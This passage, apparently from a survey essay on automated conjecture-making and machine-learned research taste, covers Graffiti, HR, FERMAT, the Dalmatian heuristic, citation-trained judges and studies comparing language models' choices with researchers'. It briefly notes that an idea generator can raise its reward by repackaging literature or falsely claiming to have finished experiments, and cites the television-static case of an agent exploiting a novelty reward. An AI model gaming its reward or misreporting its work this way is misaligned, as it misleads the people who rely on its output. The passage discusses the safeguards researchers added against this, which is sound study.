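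These results suggest that a mathematician's setup already points towards the theorem, and that several parts of it contain the same hints. But the score measures recovery of a question that people had already chosen, not how good the question is. An audit also found possible hints of the answer in 58 of the 61 setups, and LaHue and colleagues kept these setups after trying to reduce the hints. Their only expert rated 15 separate conjectures without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.60. The model wrote only one conjecture each time, so there was no filter to compare.

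*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) varied both the starting theory and the measure of interestingness. Its system, FERMAT, builds concepts with rules like HR's and uses the measure to decide which concept to develop next. Runs that began with a larger theory scored higher. Among the fixed measures, random scores and novelty did worst, and measures that a language model wrote and improved beat the hand-written ones in elementary number theory and finite fields. But the system scored a point only when it reached a concept on a list of well-known ones. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) makes a related objection, that a system of this kind still measures interestingness by the production of concepts alone.

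*Conjecturing-Based Discovery of Patterns in Data*, by Brooks, Edwards, Larson, Van Cleemput and colleagues, applied the Dalmatian heuristic outside mathematics, to ordinary tables of data. It compared the heuristic with symbolic regression, a family of methods that search for formulas fitting the data. The heuristic recovered known relationships, including one based on the law of gravity. This is good evidence that the heuristic does not depend on the field, but the tables already contained the quantities that the known relationships connect.

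### An experiment that would separate them

DeLaVina ended her history by suggesting that somebody analyse each of Graffiti's heuristics on particular types of database. A fuller version would run every filter on every setup and ask experts to rate the conjectures without knowing which combination produced them. No study described here did this, but the filters can be compared by hand on the run with 5 and 16. Graffiti.pc has an option to reject bounds that are exact for too few objects, and setting that minimum to one gives a second filter. With 5 and 16 stored, both filters end with the same false conjecture. With 6 added, the Dalmatian heuristic by itself keeps "distinct prime factors" and the stricter filter keeps nothing. In this run, adding 6 changed the result under both filters, but the choice of filter made a difference only after 6 was added.

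A serious version could use graph theory and vary three parts of the setup. An expert would choose the quantities, the stored graphs and the target in some runs, and a computer would draw them at random from a library in others, which gives eight setups. There could be four filters:

- the Dalmatian heuristic
- Davila's filter in TxGraffiti, which also prefers bounds with more general conditions
- a plain ranking by touch number
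- a random draw from the bounds that hold for every stored graph, as a control

Ten conjectures from each of the 32 combinations would make 320. Fajtlowicz went through 92 in less than half an hour, so an expert working at his pace could read all 320 in under two hours, although careful judgements would take longer.

Every run should use the same candidate generator and try the same number of expressions, with no time limit. Before experts rate the conjectures, the experiment should run a separate search for counterexamples, equally thorough for every combination, so that the experts don't spend their time on statements like the permanent bound. It should also report the share of conjectures that were false and the share that were already known.

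Human experts could rate the conjectures using the method in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), which uses language models as judges. A judge sees two conjectures, with any objections that independent checkers have confirmed, and says which would contribute more. Each pair appears in both orders to cancel out any preference for the conjecture shown first. Adding conjectures from published papers to the same pool could set a standard.

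If the quality of the conjectures comes mainly from the filters, the Dalmatian heuristic applied to randomly chosen quantities and graphs should beat a random draw using an expert's choices. If it comes mainly from people, the random draw should win. Given the matrix runs, a mixed result seems more likely, in which a good filter adds a lot to a sensible setup and little to a bad one. The filter's share of the credit would then depend on the setup.

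The choice of target is harder to test, because every conjecture names its target, so blind rating can't hide it. An expert on domination will probably prefer bounds on the domination number, however that target was chosen. Raters from several parts of graph theory would reduce this bias, but a random target that nobody studies will still look unpromising to all of them. If such a target has unexpected value, that would show only when researchers took up the conjectures about it, which could take years.

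## Whether a program can tell which conjectures are worth pursuing

Comparing filters or setups requires a way to tell good conjectures from poor ones. Experts can judge them, but a program that needs an expert's opinion on every conjecture hasn't automated that judgement. People who think taste can be mechanized therefore need a score that a program can compute on its own and that picks out the conjectures researchers will later value. Their opponents expect any such score to depend on human interests at some point.

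### The only even prime

Colton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the concept of an even prime, whose only example is 2. They imagine one program that rates the concept interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime, and another that rates it dull because it has only one example. Both programs would use the same measure, the share of stored objects that fit the concept, which Colton and colleagues call its applicability. If a program stored the numbers from 1 to 20, for example, the applicability would be 8/20 for primes, 10/20 for even numbers and 1/20 for even primes.

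These two programs are hypothetical, but real ones differed in much the same way. AM gave a concept a low score if it still had few examples after several attempts to find more. GT, a graph theory program by Susan Epstein, discarded such concepts. HR's parsimony measure, by contrast, gives higher scores to concepts with small tables. AM rated a concept with no examples as dull, but one of its rules rated the conjecture that the concept has no examples as interesting.

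A concept with few examples may offer little to study, but a preference for small tables helps control the size of HR's search. The figure of 1 in 20 doesn't show which reason matters more, so the critics are right on one point: a measurement can't establish worth until someone decides whether a low figure is good or bad. But a programmer can make that choice once for all later runs, or let a program learn it from data.

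### Two verdicts on a theorem about divisors

Researchers disagree about the value of HR's theorem that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then the number of its divisors is also prime. Colton and colleagues list it among HR's interesting theorems without saying why, while Larson and Van Cleemput expect it to be useless for research unless somebody already wants to know when these quantities are prime.

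The theorem has a short proof. Suppose a number's divisor sum is prime. The number can't be the product of two numbers greater than 1 that share no factor, because its divisor sum would then be the product of theirs. So it must be a power of one prime, pᵏ. Its k + 1 divisors are 1, p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, and they add up to (pᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(p − 1). If k + 1 had a divisor m other than 1 and itself, (pᵐ − 1)/(p − 1) would divide this sum and be greater than 1 and smaller than the sum, so the sum would not be prime. Therefore k + 1 is prime. The converse fails, because 3 has a prime number of divisors, two, but their sum is 4.

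When p is 2, the sum is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, so HR's theorem includes the old result that 2ⁿ − 1 can be prime only if n is prime. Mathematicians have looked for primes of this form, called Mersenne primes, for centuries, partly because each one gives an even perfect number. People were therefore already interested in at least one case of the question HR's theorem addresses.

Larson and Van Cleemput may still be right that the theorem is of no use, since the case people cared about was already settled and the same argument covers the others. But it takes some mathematics to see that their condition is partly met. A program that searched a list of open questions for "sum of divisors" could easily miss the connection with Mersenne primes. Existing interest is a reasonable standard, but applying it requires recognising a known question when it is worded differently.

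### Scores that a program computes for itself

Some internal scores, such as Wang's test for deep theorems and HR's rating of proved conjectures, come too late to help anyone choose a problem because they require a proof. Larson points out that Wang's proposals are for judging theorems, not for choosing which unproved statements to try to prove. The difficulty of a proof can matter a great deal to a theorem's standing. Colton and colleagues think Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, could easily have ended up in the appendix of a number theory textbook if it had been easier to prove.

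Other scores are available immediately, but some change during a run. HR's surprise score for a conjecture is fixed, but its novelty score for a concept depends partly on what else HR has built in that run, so it is not a stable estimate of the concept's value to a mathematician. Colton and colleagues quote the mathematician John Conway's remark that a good conjecture "should be outrageous", and HR's nearest equivalent is its surprise score.

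Tsoukalas and colleagues used FERMAT to try to learn a measure of interestingness instead of writing one by hand. At each step the system can make a definition with one of nine rules, make a conjecture with one of four rules, or send a conjecture to an automatic prover. The measure is a short Python function that scores each item, and a fixed procedure uses the scores to choose what to build on. A run earns one point for each item it reaches on a fixed list of well-known concepts, conjectures and theorems.

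To find good measures, they had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write and revise the functions over 64 rounds. The functions whose runs reached more items on the list became examples for the next round. In one version, called EvoAbstract, a language model also picked out useful pieces of code from the best functions every eight rounds so that later functions could reuse them. The version without this step follows an earlier method, FunSearch.

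They compared these evolved measures with random choice, with HR's measures, and with 64 functions that a larger model, GPT-4o, wrote without feedback. Each run lasted 60 seconds. The table gives the average number of listed items that a run reached from each of three starting points. The first had only zero, adding 1, and equality. The second had basic arithmetic. The third was a finite field with 27 elements, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as with fractions.

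| Measure guiding the run | Zero, adding 1 and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o's functions, average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o's functions, best | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved, FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
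| Evolved, EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |
| Items on the list | 180 | 180 | 67 |

Comprehensibility, which is 1 divided by the number of steps used to build a concept, is the best evidence here that a score can work without human judgement. Although nobody fitted it to the list, choosing concepts by this score reached about twice as many listed items as choosing at random. This is probably because elementary mathematics consists largely of concepts that take few steps to build, and a one-minute run can't get far beyond them. Simplicity might be much less useful for finding concepts that matter to research.

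The poor result for novelty is harder to interpret. The formula printed by Tsoukalas and colleagues calculates the share of items that sort the examples in the same way, so the most common way of sorting them scores highest. HR's novelty measure gives the most common way the lowest score. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiment didn't test HR's measure.

In runs that started from basic arithmetic, the evolved measures reached about five times as many listed items as random choice did, though even the best average was only 13 per cent of the list. But Tsoukalas and colleagues selected and graded the measures on the same list, which gave these measures an advantage over HR's. Grading them on a different list would have been fairer. The gain from reusing code is also doubtful, because the four EvoAbstract runs from basic arithmetic varied widely, with a standard deviation of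 10.5.

People also decided what counted as success. The 180 items in number theory came from *104 Number Theory Problems*, a book for training the United States team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Tsoukalas and colleagues compiled the 67 for the finite field themselves. Goldbach's conjecture is on the number theory list, so a run that reached it would earn a point, while a better conjecture that nobody had thought of would earn none. Larson's definition of a research conjecture excludes such rediscoveries. He says that nobody would credit a program today for conjecturing that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), because the conjecture is already well known. The list can test rediscovery objectively, but it can't show whether a measure would recognise something new and valuable.

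Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the measures and the resulting theories. Some measures scored equality far too highly, which filled the theories with redundant or empty statements. The runs reached few of the listed conjectures, probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than a definition. The functions that GPT-4o wrote without feedback tended to reward concepts with many steps and many connections. This resembles a standard that Larson takes from the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who held that an idea is significant if it connects naturally with many others. In FERMAT, however, these functions often gave high scores to irrelevant starting concepts and led runs away from the list. A theory that has been growing for a minute may be too small for connections to indicate significance in Hardy's sense.

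### Agreement with people's ratings

Another possibility is to compare a program's ratings of problems with people's. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues collected 822 ratings from 111 people and compared them with the ratings of 12 language models.

Of the 111 people, 63 came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each of them rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Mishra and colleagues took eight problems from American school contests and wrote a variant of each, for example with larger numbers or an extra step. They added two control problems, for 18 in all. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and they excluded six people who rated it above 90 for interest.

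The squared correlation between each model's average ratings for interest and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Splitting the people into two groups and comparing their average ratings in the same way gave 0.71. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would. A model can score above 0.71 because the average of half the people is noisier than the average of all of them.

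This is a good result for the models, but it depends on very few problems. If the correlation included the controls, the sum 28 + 13 would have raised it, since almost any judge would rate that problem low. Also, the raters were members of the public with some background in mathematics, so the result doesn't show that models share mathematicians' preferences.

The models did less well at matching how much people disagreed. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move along the scale to match another set. The distance between the two groups of people was 9.5 points. For the models, it ranged from 12.4 for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 21.9 for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-5, though newer and more capable, was almost as far from people, at 21.2. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier,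 so current ones may give different results.

The other 48 participants were competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each rated four Olympiad problems, one of which was the same for everybody. Most of the others got only one or two ratings, too few to compare people with models problem by problem. Mishra and colleagues therefore asked for reasons. The three that competitors chose most often for finding a problem interesting were:

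- The statement is simple and elegant.
- The solution needs no sophisticated techniques or theorems.
- The solution is elegant.

Two of these three reasons concern the solution. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and the competitors could choose to see them before rating the problems. Someone choosing a research problem has no solution to look at, so part of what the competitors valued would be missing.

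Competitors also differed in how much weight they gave each reason, but when Mishra and colleagues asked each model the same questions 50 times, most models used only one or two of the four levels of importance for each reason. If mathematicians differ as the competitors did, a program that matches their average would miss problems that a few of them would find very interesting. One graph theorist with a strong interest in a conjecture may be enough to get it proved.

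An interesting problem is also not always worth pursuing, since a contest problem can be delightful but have no consequence for research. Mishra and colleagues suggest that judgements of interest might have to meet a higher standard for models to choose problems in research mathematics.

### Graffiti's eighty papers

Uptake avoids this difficulty because it records what researchers did, and Graffiti has one of the longest records. Its conjectures had inspired about eighty papers by 2004, according to DeLaVina, as well as parts of five doctoral theses. Fajtlowicz's list of the conjectures, *Written on the Wall*, had by then reached at least number 895, a fullerene conjecture cited by Larson and Van Cleemput, which gives about one paper for every eleven conjectures.

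This ratio isn't a success rate, because several papers may deal with one conjecture. The bound on the radius has at least three proofs, and two groups published proofs of Graffiti's conjecture that the independence number is at least the residue. One paper may also deal with many conjectures, as when Tony Brewster, Michael Dinneen and Vance Faber tested over 200 of them in the early 1990s on every graph with ten or fewer vertices. Researchers may also have settled some conjectures without publishing.

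Because Fajtlowicz chose which conjectures to announce, the eighty papers are evidence about the program and Fajtlowicz together.

Attention also affected uptake. Fajtlowicz sent the list, first by post and later by email, to interested researchers, who were the people most likely to work on the conjectures. Some of the work was done by one of his students, Shui-Tain Chen, who refuted conjecture 112 in 1988, later proved that it held for trees, and wrote her 1990 thesis on selected conjectures of Graffiti. Larson gives other reasons to doubt that publication shows a conjecture is interesting. A researcher may pick a statement because its new concepts will supply enough basic results for a dissertation, and a reviewer may recommend a paper because its author is well known.

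The biggest gap in this record is the lack of a control group. Nobody circulated the conjectures that the filters or Fajtlowicz had rejected, so there is no rate to compare with one paper in eleven. If Fajtlowicz had sent graph theorists a list of the rejected conjectures, some of those might have led to papers too. Comparing the two rates would have shown how much the papers owed to the quality of the selection and how much to his contacts.

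The low rate also weakens Larson and Van Cleemput's example of the geometry conjectures that started no research. There were only about twenty of them, numbers 726 to 744a on the list. At one paper for every eleven conjectures, twenty would lead to about two papers on average. If papers were spread at random, a batch of twenty would get none about one time in six. The real chance is higher because papers cluster on a few popular conjectures. Lack of interest may still explain why these conjectures led to no papers, but a batch of twenty is only weak evidence for it.

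A program can also attract attention without mathematicians taking up its conjectures. *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) describes a program that proposes formulas for fundamental constants such as π, and the work appeared in *Nature* in 2021. Publication there shows that the journal valued the project as a whole. Judging the formulas would require knowing which ones mathematicians went on to prove, refute or use, and whether any already followed from known results, since a formula can be correct and new to the program without adding anything to mathematics.

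### Judging before the work is done

We learn whether mathematicians take up a conjecture too late to help anyone choose it, unless a model can learn to predict uptake from records such as citations. Ratings can come earlier, but a rating of an unproved conjecture is a forecast, and such forecasts are uncertain. Of the seven conjectures that DeLaVina and Fajtlowicz picked from Graffiti's output, four turned out within days to be false or easy to prove, and DeLaVina gives no resolution for the other three. However, a conjecture that is settled quickly can still be useful.

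When known theorems are in the store, a program can use the Dalmatian heuristic's significance test to judge conjectured bounds before anyone has tried to prove them. The test depends on human judgement for the theorems and the target, but people need to supply that judgement only once for a whole list of conjectures.

Colton and colleagues take a similar view, though most of their survey is about internal measures. They advise developers to give a program a definite task where they can and to build its measures around that task. They reserve novelty, surprise and the other internal measures for cases where this isn't possible. Both groups therefore think a program does better with a purpose people have given it, though they disagree about the theorem on divisors.

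Conjectures can serve a purpose without anyone having to judge each one. Larson and Van Cleemput tried their program on Chomp, a game in which two players take turns removing cookies from a rectangular board. Taking a cookie also removes all those below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the poisoned cookie in the top left corner loses. They gave the program 26 winning positions and 12 quantities, such as the number of cookies on the diagonal, and it conjectured bounds that winning positions satisfy. A player could then choose the move that leaves the opponent a position satisfying the fewest of these bounds.

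A program could score its conjectures about Chomp by how many games they help it win. Larson and Van Cleemput reported the conjectures but no results of play, so they didn't test this. The rules determine who wins, so the scoring wouldn't require experts, but somebody would still have to choose the game. Most research mathematics has no equivalent of winning.

A closer equivalent in mathematics is how well a bound predicts a quantity that is hard to compute. The best example is the Lovász number, an upper bound on a graph's independence number that a computer can calculate efficiently. Larson and Van Cleemput computed both numbers for all graphs with up to ten vertices, more than 12 million, and rounding the Lovász number down gave the exact independence number in every case. For a ring of five vertices, the Lovász number is about 2.24 and the independence number is 2. They know of no lower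 bound that does as well. The residue, a lower bound that can be very good for small graphs, gets worse as graphs grow.

A program could discover this difference from a table alone and conclude that a new lower bound would add more than a new upper bound. It could do the same for every quantity in a library and look for the largest gap between the known bounds and the true values. But it would find gaps just as easily for quantities that nobody uses as for the independence number. A table of graphs doesn't show how the independence number is connected to other hard problems, so the program would have to learn that from the mathematical literature or from a person.

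## Research taste learned from records of human choices

A program that optimizes a hand-written measure can score well in ways its designer never intended. An agent that earns points for seeing what it cannot predict, for example, can keep earning them by watching television static. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune used this problem to argue against writing formulas for how interesting a task is. They worked on open-ended learning, in which a program keeps taking on new tasks, and they wanted it to skip tasks that it could learn but nobody would care about, such as small variations on what it could already do. They asked a language model which tasks were interesting, because such models learn from huge amounts of text in which people say what interests or bores them. Agents that trained on the model's choices did better than agents that trained on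 random tasks or on whatever they were learning fastest.

FERMAT still used a formula as its measure, but had a language model write it. Several studies from 2026 instead derive the measure from records of what researchers cited, planned, published or rated.

### Learning to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect over time:

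I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t, and E is the expected value. A model has good judgement if, given two papers from the same field and period, it usually picks the one with the larger I. It has good ideas if the ideas it proposes would have a large I. Tong and colleagues call the two abilities together scientific taste.

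The training data came from 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024. Each pair contained two papers from the same subfield and about the same date, whose citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30 per cent of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, of which 83 per cent were in physics and about 4 per cent in mathematics. The model read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasoned in writing, and received a reward if it named the more cited one.

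The tests presented each pair of papers twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that always picks the first paper therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time averages 25 per cent. The table gives results for the larger of Tong and colleagues' two main judges, which is built on the open model Qwen3-30B.

| Test | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
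|---|---|---|---|
| Papers like those in the training data | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Biology preprints, a field absent from training | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

On the first test, the judge did best in mathematics, at 89.7 per cent. It also improved from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on 194 pairs of papers published after the release of Qwen3-30B, so its gains did not come only from memorising which papers became famous. A separate version that Tong and colleagues trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics and mathematics, though by less.

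GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent on the first test, about one point below the trained judge. This result fits the argument in *OMNI* that language models pick up much of what people find interesting from ordinary text.

The test pairs were fairly clear-cut, because the citation counts in the first test had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. More importantly, the judge read abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the findings. A model can predict that a strong result will attract citations without knowing whether the question looked good beforehand.

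### Rewarding ideas with a learned judge

Tong and colleagues then used their smaller judge, built on a model of about four billion parameters, to train an idea generator. They gave the generator the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and asked for a follow-up idea, also written as a title and abstract. For each paper, the generator wrote eight ideas and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of the other seven it beat.

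Tong and colleagues evaluated the results by asking three other language models which of two ideas would be cited more and taking the majority vote. On 200 papers held back from training, this panel chose the larger generator's ideas over those of the same model before training 81.5 per cent of the time. The figure was still 73.0 per cent when the judge supplying the rewards had no training on citations. Equal generators would each win half the time, so most of the gain came from optimizing against a language model's judgments, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 points. The panel had picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4 per cent of the time, but that doesn't show that it can judge ideas nobody has carried out, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that these ideas were not carried out.

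In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to learn the taste of individual researchers rather than a single community standard. They collected 400 research requests that people had sent to Hypogenic AI and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two doctoral researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, as did three language models standing in for researchers: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and tested it on 80 requests it had not seen.

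The model trained on the first doctoral researcher's ratings put 76.6 per cent of that person's pairs in the right order, and the model trained on the second's ratings ordered 74.7 per cent of the same pairs correctly. For the second researcher's pairs the figures were 80.0 and 74.6 per cent. Most of what a model learned from one person therefore held for the other. The model trained on Haiku's ratings got only 54.4 and 45.8 per cent for the two people, about what guessing would give. Part of that gap may arise because only the models trained on language models' ratings also saw a review of the literature. Even so, the gap is a reason to be careful with Tong and colleagues' panel, which consisted entirely of language models.

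Gu and colleagues next trained an idea generator for each rater. Its reward was

R = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty.

The taste score came from that rater's reward model. Another language model set the quality penalties, each between 0 and 1, for weaknesses in faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. A rewriting step removed promotional wording from each idea before the reward model scored it. Gu and colleagues added these safeguards because a generator can raise its predicted score without pleasing the researcher, for example by repackaging existing literature or falsely claiming to have finished experiments.

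Their experiments show how much the safeguards matter. They trained one generator for Terra with the full reward and another without the quality penalties. Terra preferred the full version's idea in 69 of 76 comparisons, even though the reward without the penalties was still learned from Terra's own ratings. The complaint in *OMNI* about hand-written measures therefore applies to learned ones too, and the remedy here was a list of five qualities written by people.

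The reward model also seems to have been a weak filter when used alone. In one baseline, an untrained generator wrote eight ideas and Terra's reward model picked the one it scored highest. In another, the same generator wrote a single idea, with no filtering. With Terra as the judge, the trained generator beat each baseline by 60 comparisons to 16. The equal margins suggest that filtering didn't help, though Gu and colleagues didn't compare the two baselines directly.

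The evidence that the generators suit real people is weak. The two doctoral researchers preferred ideas from their own generators to those of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Chance alone would give 17 or more about 29 per cent of the time. Only the language models compared their own generator with one trained for somebody else, and they preferred their own in all six match-ups.

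### Comparing models' choices with researchers' choices

A paper's future work section records what its authors would do next, whereas citations accumulate only after researchers have chosen a problem. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a test from 19 machine learning papers that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026. Each question gave a project's goal, hypotheses and main results, followed by two possible next steps, one from the paper's authors and the other from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra tested eight models on 80 such pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

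Depending on the model, the models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of the pairs, and the alternative in both orders for 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. For the other pairs, the choice changed with the order. The disagreements were not random, because at least four models chose the alternative in 24 of the 80 pairs. Most of these choices also stayed the same when the question was reworded.

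One project was a scientific assistant made of several agents, which sent tasks to the right agent 90 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted to explore better software for coordinating the agents, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose to make the agents more reliable over long tasks, noting that a ten-step task with 90 per cent accuracy at each step would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. When asked which direction the researchers would choose, the same model picked the correct answer, so a model can predict a researcher's preference and still choose differently.

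Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct, and there are good reasons not to. The authors' option was closer in wording to the project description in 64 of the 80 pairs, so always picking the closer text would have matched the authors' choice 80 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models did. In a small pilot, ten people picked the authors' option in 58 of 95 choices. They saw each pair in only one order, so their result isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, but it suggests that other researchers would often have chosen differently too.

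In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with whole research communities. They collected the literature of four areas up to the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents built on six models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with 11,566 papers that the same communities published between January and August 2026.

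To compare ideas, a language model summarized each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checked each 2026 paper against the five most similar proposals and marked the headings on which they agreed. Agreement counted for more on headings where it was rarer. The weight of a heading is −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree on that heading with another 2026 paper, so the weight is 1 when p is 1/2 and 4 when p is 1/16.

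By this measure, the 2026 papers matched one another at a rate of 10.5 to 13.9 per cent, depending on the area. On average, the agents reached about 18 per cent of that human level, and about 26 per cent of the human level on a similar measure of which earlier papers they cited. Assigning the agents a topic, showing them a map of the field or one another's proposals, or having them write up to 17 times as many proposals made little difference.

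Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents are limited less by their ability to choose what to work on than by their ability to decide how to do it. The agents matched human papers on problems far more often than on approaches, but human papers matched one another in the same pattern. The table therefore divides the agents' level of matching by the level among human papers, for agents that received no topic.

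| Area | Llama 4 Scout, problem | Llama 4 Scout, approach | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, problem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 25% | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Code generation | 27% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| World models | 16% | 17% | 12% | 4% |
| Automated research | 36% | 75% | 11% | 6% |

Few human papers match on approach, so those percentages are rough. But in three of the four areas, Llama 4 Scout fell further short on problems than on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did relatively better on problems in three areas, though it never exceeded 12 per cent of the human level. When its agents chose their own directions in automated research, they covered 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the human papers. Agents that received topics and saw one another's proposals covered 192, but Zhong and colleagues had drawn those topics from the existing literature. So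 the agents had trouble choosing both problems and approaches, at least when nobody gave them a direction.

A proposal that does not closely match human papers may be poor or only unusual. Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. Proposals that matched no human paper scored about as well overall as those that did, but reviewers rated them less likely to succeed (46.6 against 54.2). Zhong and colleagues infer that unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

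This inference is shaky. The reviewers saw the abstracts, and the abstract of a published paper normally makes clear that somebody has already done the work, which helps its ratings for feasibility and expected success. The reviewers also labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, so they often guessed what they were rating. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than the other five models but received the lowest ratings. Zhong and colleagues say in an appendix that their scores describe a community's choices and that a high or low match does not by itself imply anything about quality.

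### Why the results differ

Tong and colleagues claim that AI can learn scientific taste, while Zhong and colleagues find that agents fall far short of it. Much of the conflict comes from the difference between their tasks. Choosing the more cited of two papers is much easier than producing, from tens of thousands of earlier papers, an idea that somebody will publish within eight months, so a model can be good at recognizing ideas people will like without being able to come up with them.

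The human papers in Zhong and colleagues' comparison also had an advantage, because a paper from July could build on one from February, while the agents had no literature from after December. This would lower the agents' scores even if their taste were as good as people's.

The standards also differ. A citation count combines many people's decisions, so individual quirks largely cancel out, while an author's next step may depend on who is in the laboratory and what equipment it has. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar pattern with contest problems, where models predicted people's average ratings much better than the spread of those ratings. The difference in standards may explain why Tong and colleagues' judge did so much better than the models in Trehan and Chopra's test. Another possible reason is that the alternatives in that test were chosen to be plausible.

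The studies disagree mainly about how well AI systems propose ideas. A panel of language models favored the ideas from Tong and colleagues' generator, but Zhong and colleagues' agents did badly against the published record and with human reviewers. No study tested Tong and colleagues' generator against the published record or with human reviewers. Until one does, the human evidence deserves more weight, especially because Gu and colleagues found that language models' ratings poorly predicted what two people liked.

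### Worth or fashion

Citing earlier work on the science of science, Trehan and Chopra object that citations and journal decisions reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of venues and network effects more than the quality of research. Tong and colleagues answer part of the objection. Their judge never sees authors' names, and training still improved its performance on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs of papers with very similar topics. So it has learned something beyond which people or broad topics are popular.

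The judge's improvement at predicting reviewers' scores is the best evidence that it learned something about quality, because reviewers score a paper without waiting for its citations. But the papers came from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, and the typical gap in scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Telling a very good submission from a very bad one takes less taste than choosing between two reasonable projects. The judge also got better at predicting online attention, which Tong and colleagues say is not a measure of quality. Attention and quality overlap, and these tests can't show how much of the judge's skill is in recognizing quality and how much is in predicting attention.

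Another difficulty is that the citation counts are early. Impact is defined as the sum of citations over all future years, but citations to the 2025 papers were counted in July 2026, when none was more than 19 months old. Some work attracts little notice at first and becomes important later, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. Early counts are hard to use in mathematics. Tong and colleagues wanted 200 pairs of mathematics papers from 2025 and found only 104, even after lowering the required gap from 32 citations to 12. The training rules also left out any pair in which both papers had fewer than eight citations, so a question that matters a great deal to only a few specialists may never enter such a record.

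Citations measure how much and how soon other researchers use a finished piece of work, which is narrower than its worth. Using them to choose problems favours questions that many people are already equipped to take up. That can be sensible for a researcher who wants readers, but it is a poor way to find a neglected question.

### Whether learned taste is borrowed taste

Critics can say that a filter learned from citations still reflects human taste. Fajtlowicz wrote his preferences into Graffiti, while Tong and colleagues' judge learned its preferences from the citations of thousands of researchers, who did not intend them for that purpose. Gu and colleagues' results support this criticism, because the model's verdicts change when the rater changes. People also chose the thresholds, the penalties and the highly cited papers from which Tong and colleagues' generator started.

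People also learn taste from a community. Students absorb it from supervisors, journals and widely cited papers. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and to Kant, who thought taste involved considering how others would judge. If learning from others makes taste borrowed, researchers' taste is borrowed too, as are their concepts and problems.

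The reply succeeds against any argument that rests only on where taste comes from. The judge's skill also carried over to later papers and other fields, which supports the reply because a copied list of verdicts wouldn't transfer that way. But Hume asked for qualified judges, and a citation count includes everyone who cited a paper, for whatever reason.

Students also learn from failed projects, including their own, and from hearing why a supervisor dropped a promising question. Citation data contain only work that somebody finished and released, so a judge trained on them gets no examples of questions that people tried and abandoned. The record of Graffiti's conjectures has the same gap. A model might learn from laboratory notes, rejected grant applications or lists of abandoned problems, but none of these four studies used such records.

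### Questions nobody has ranked

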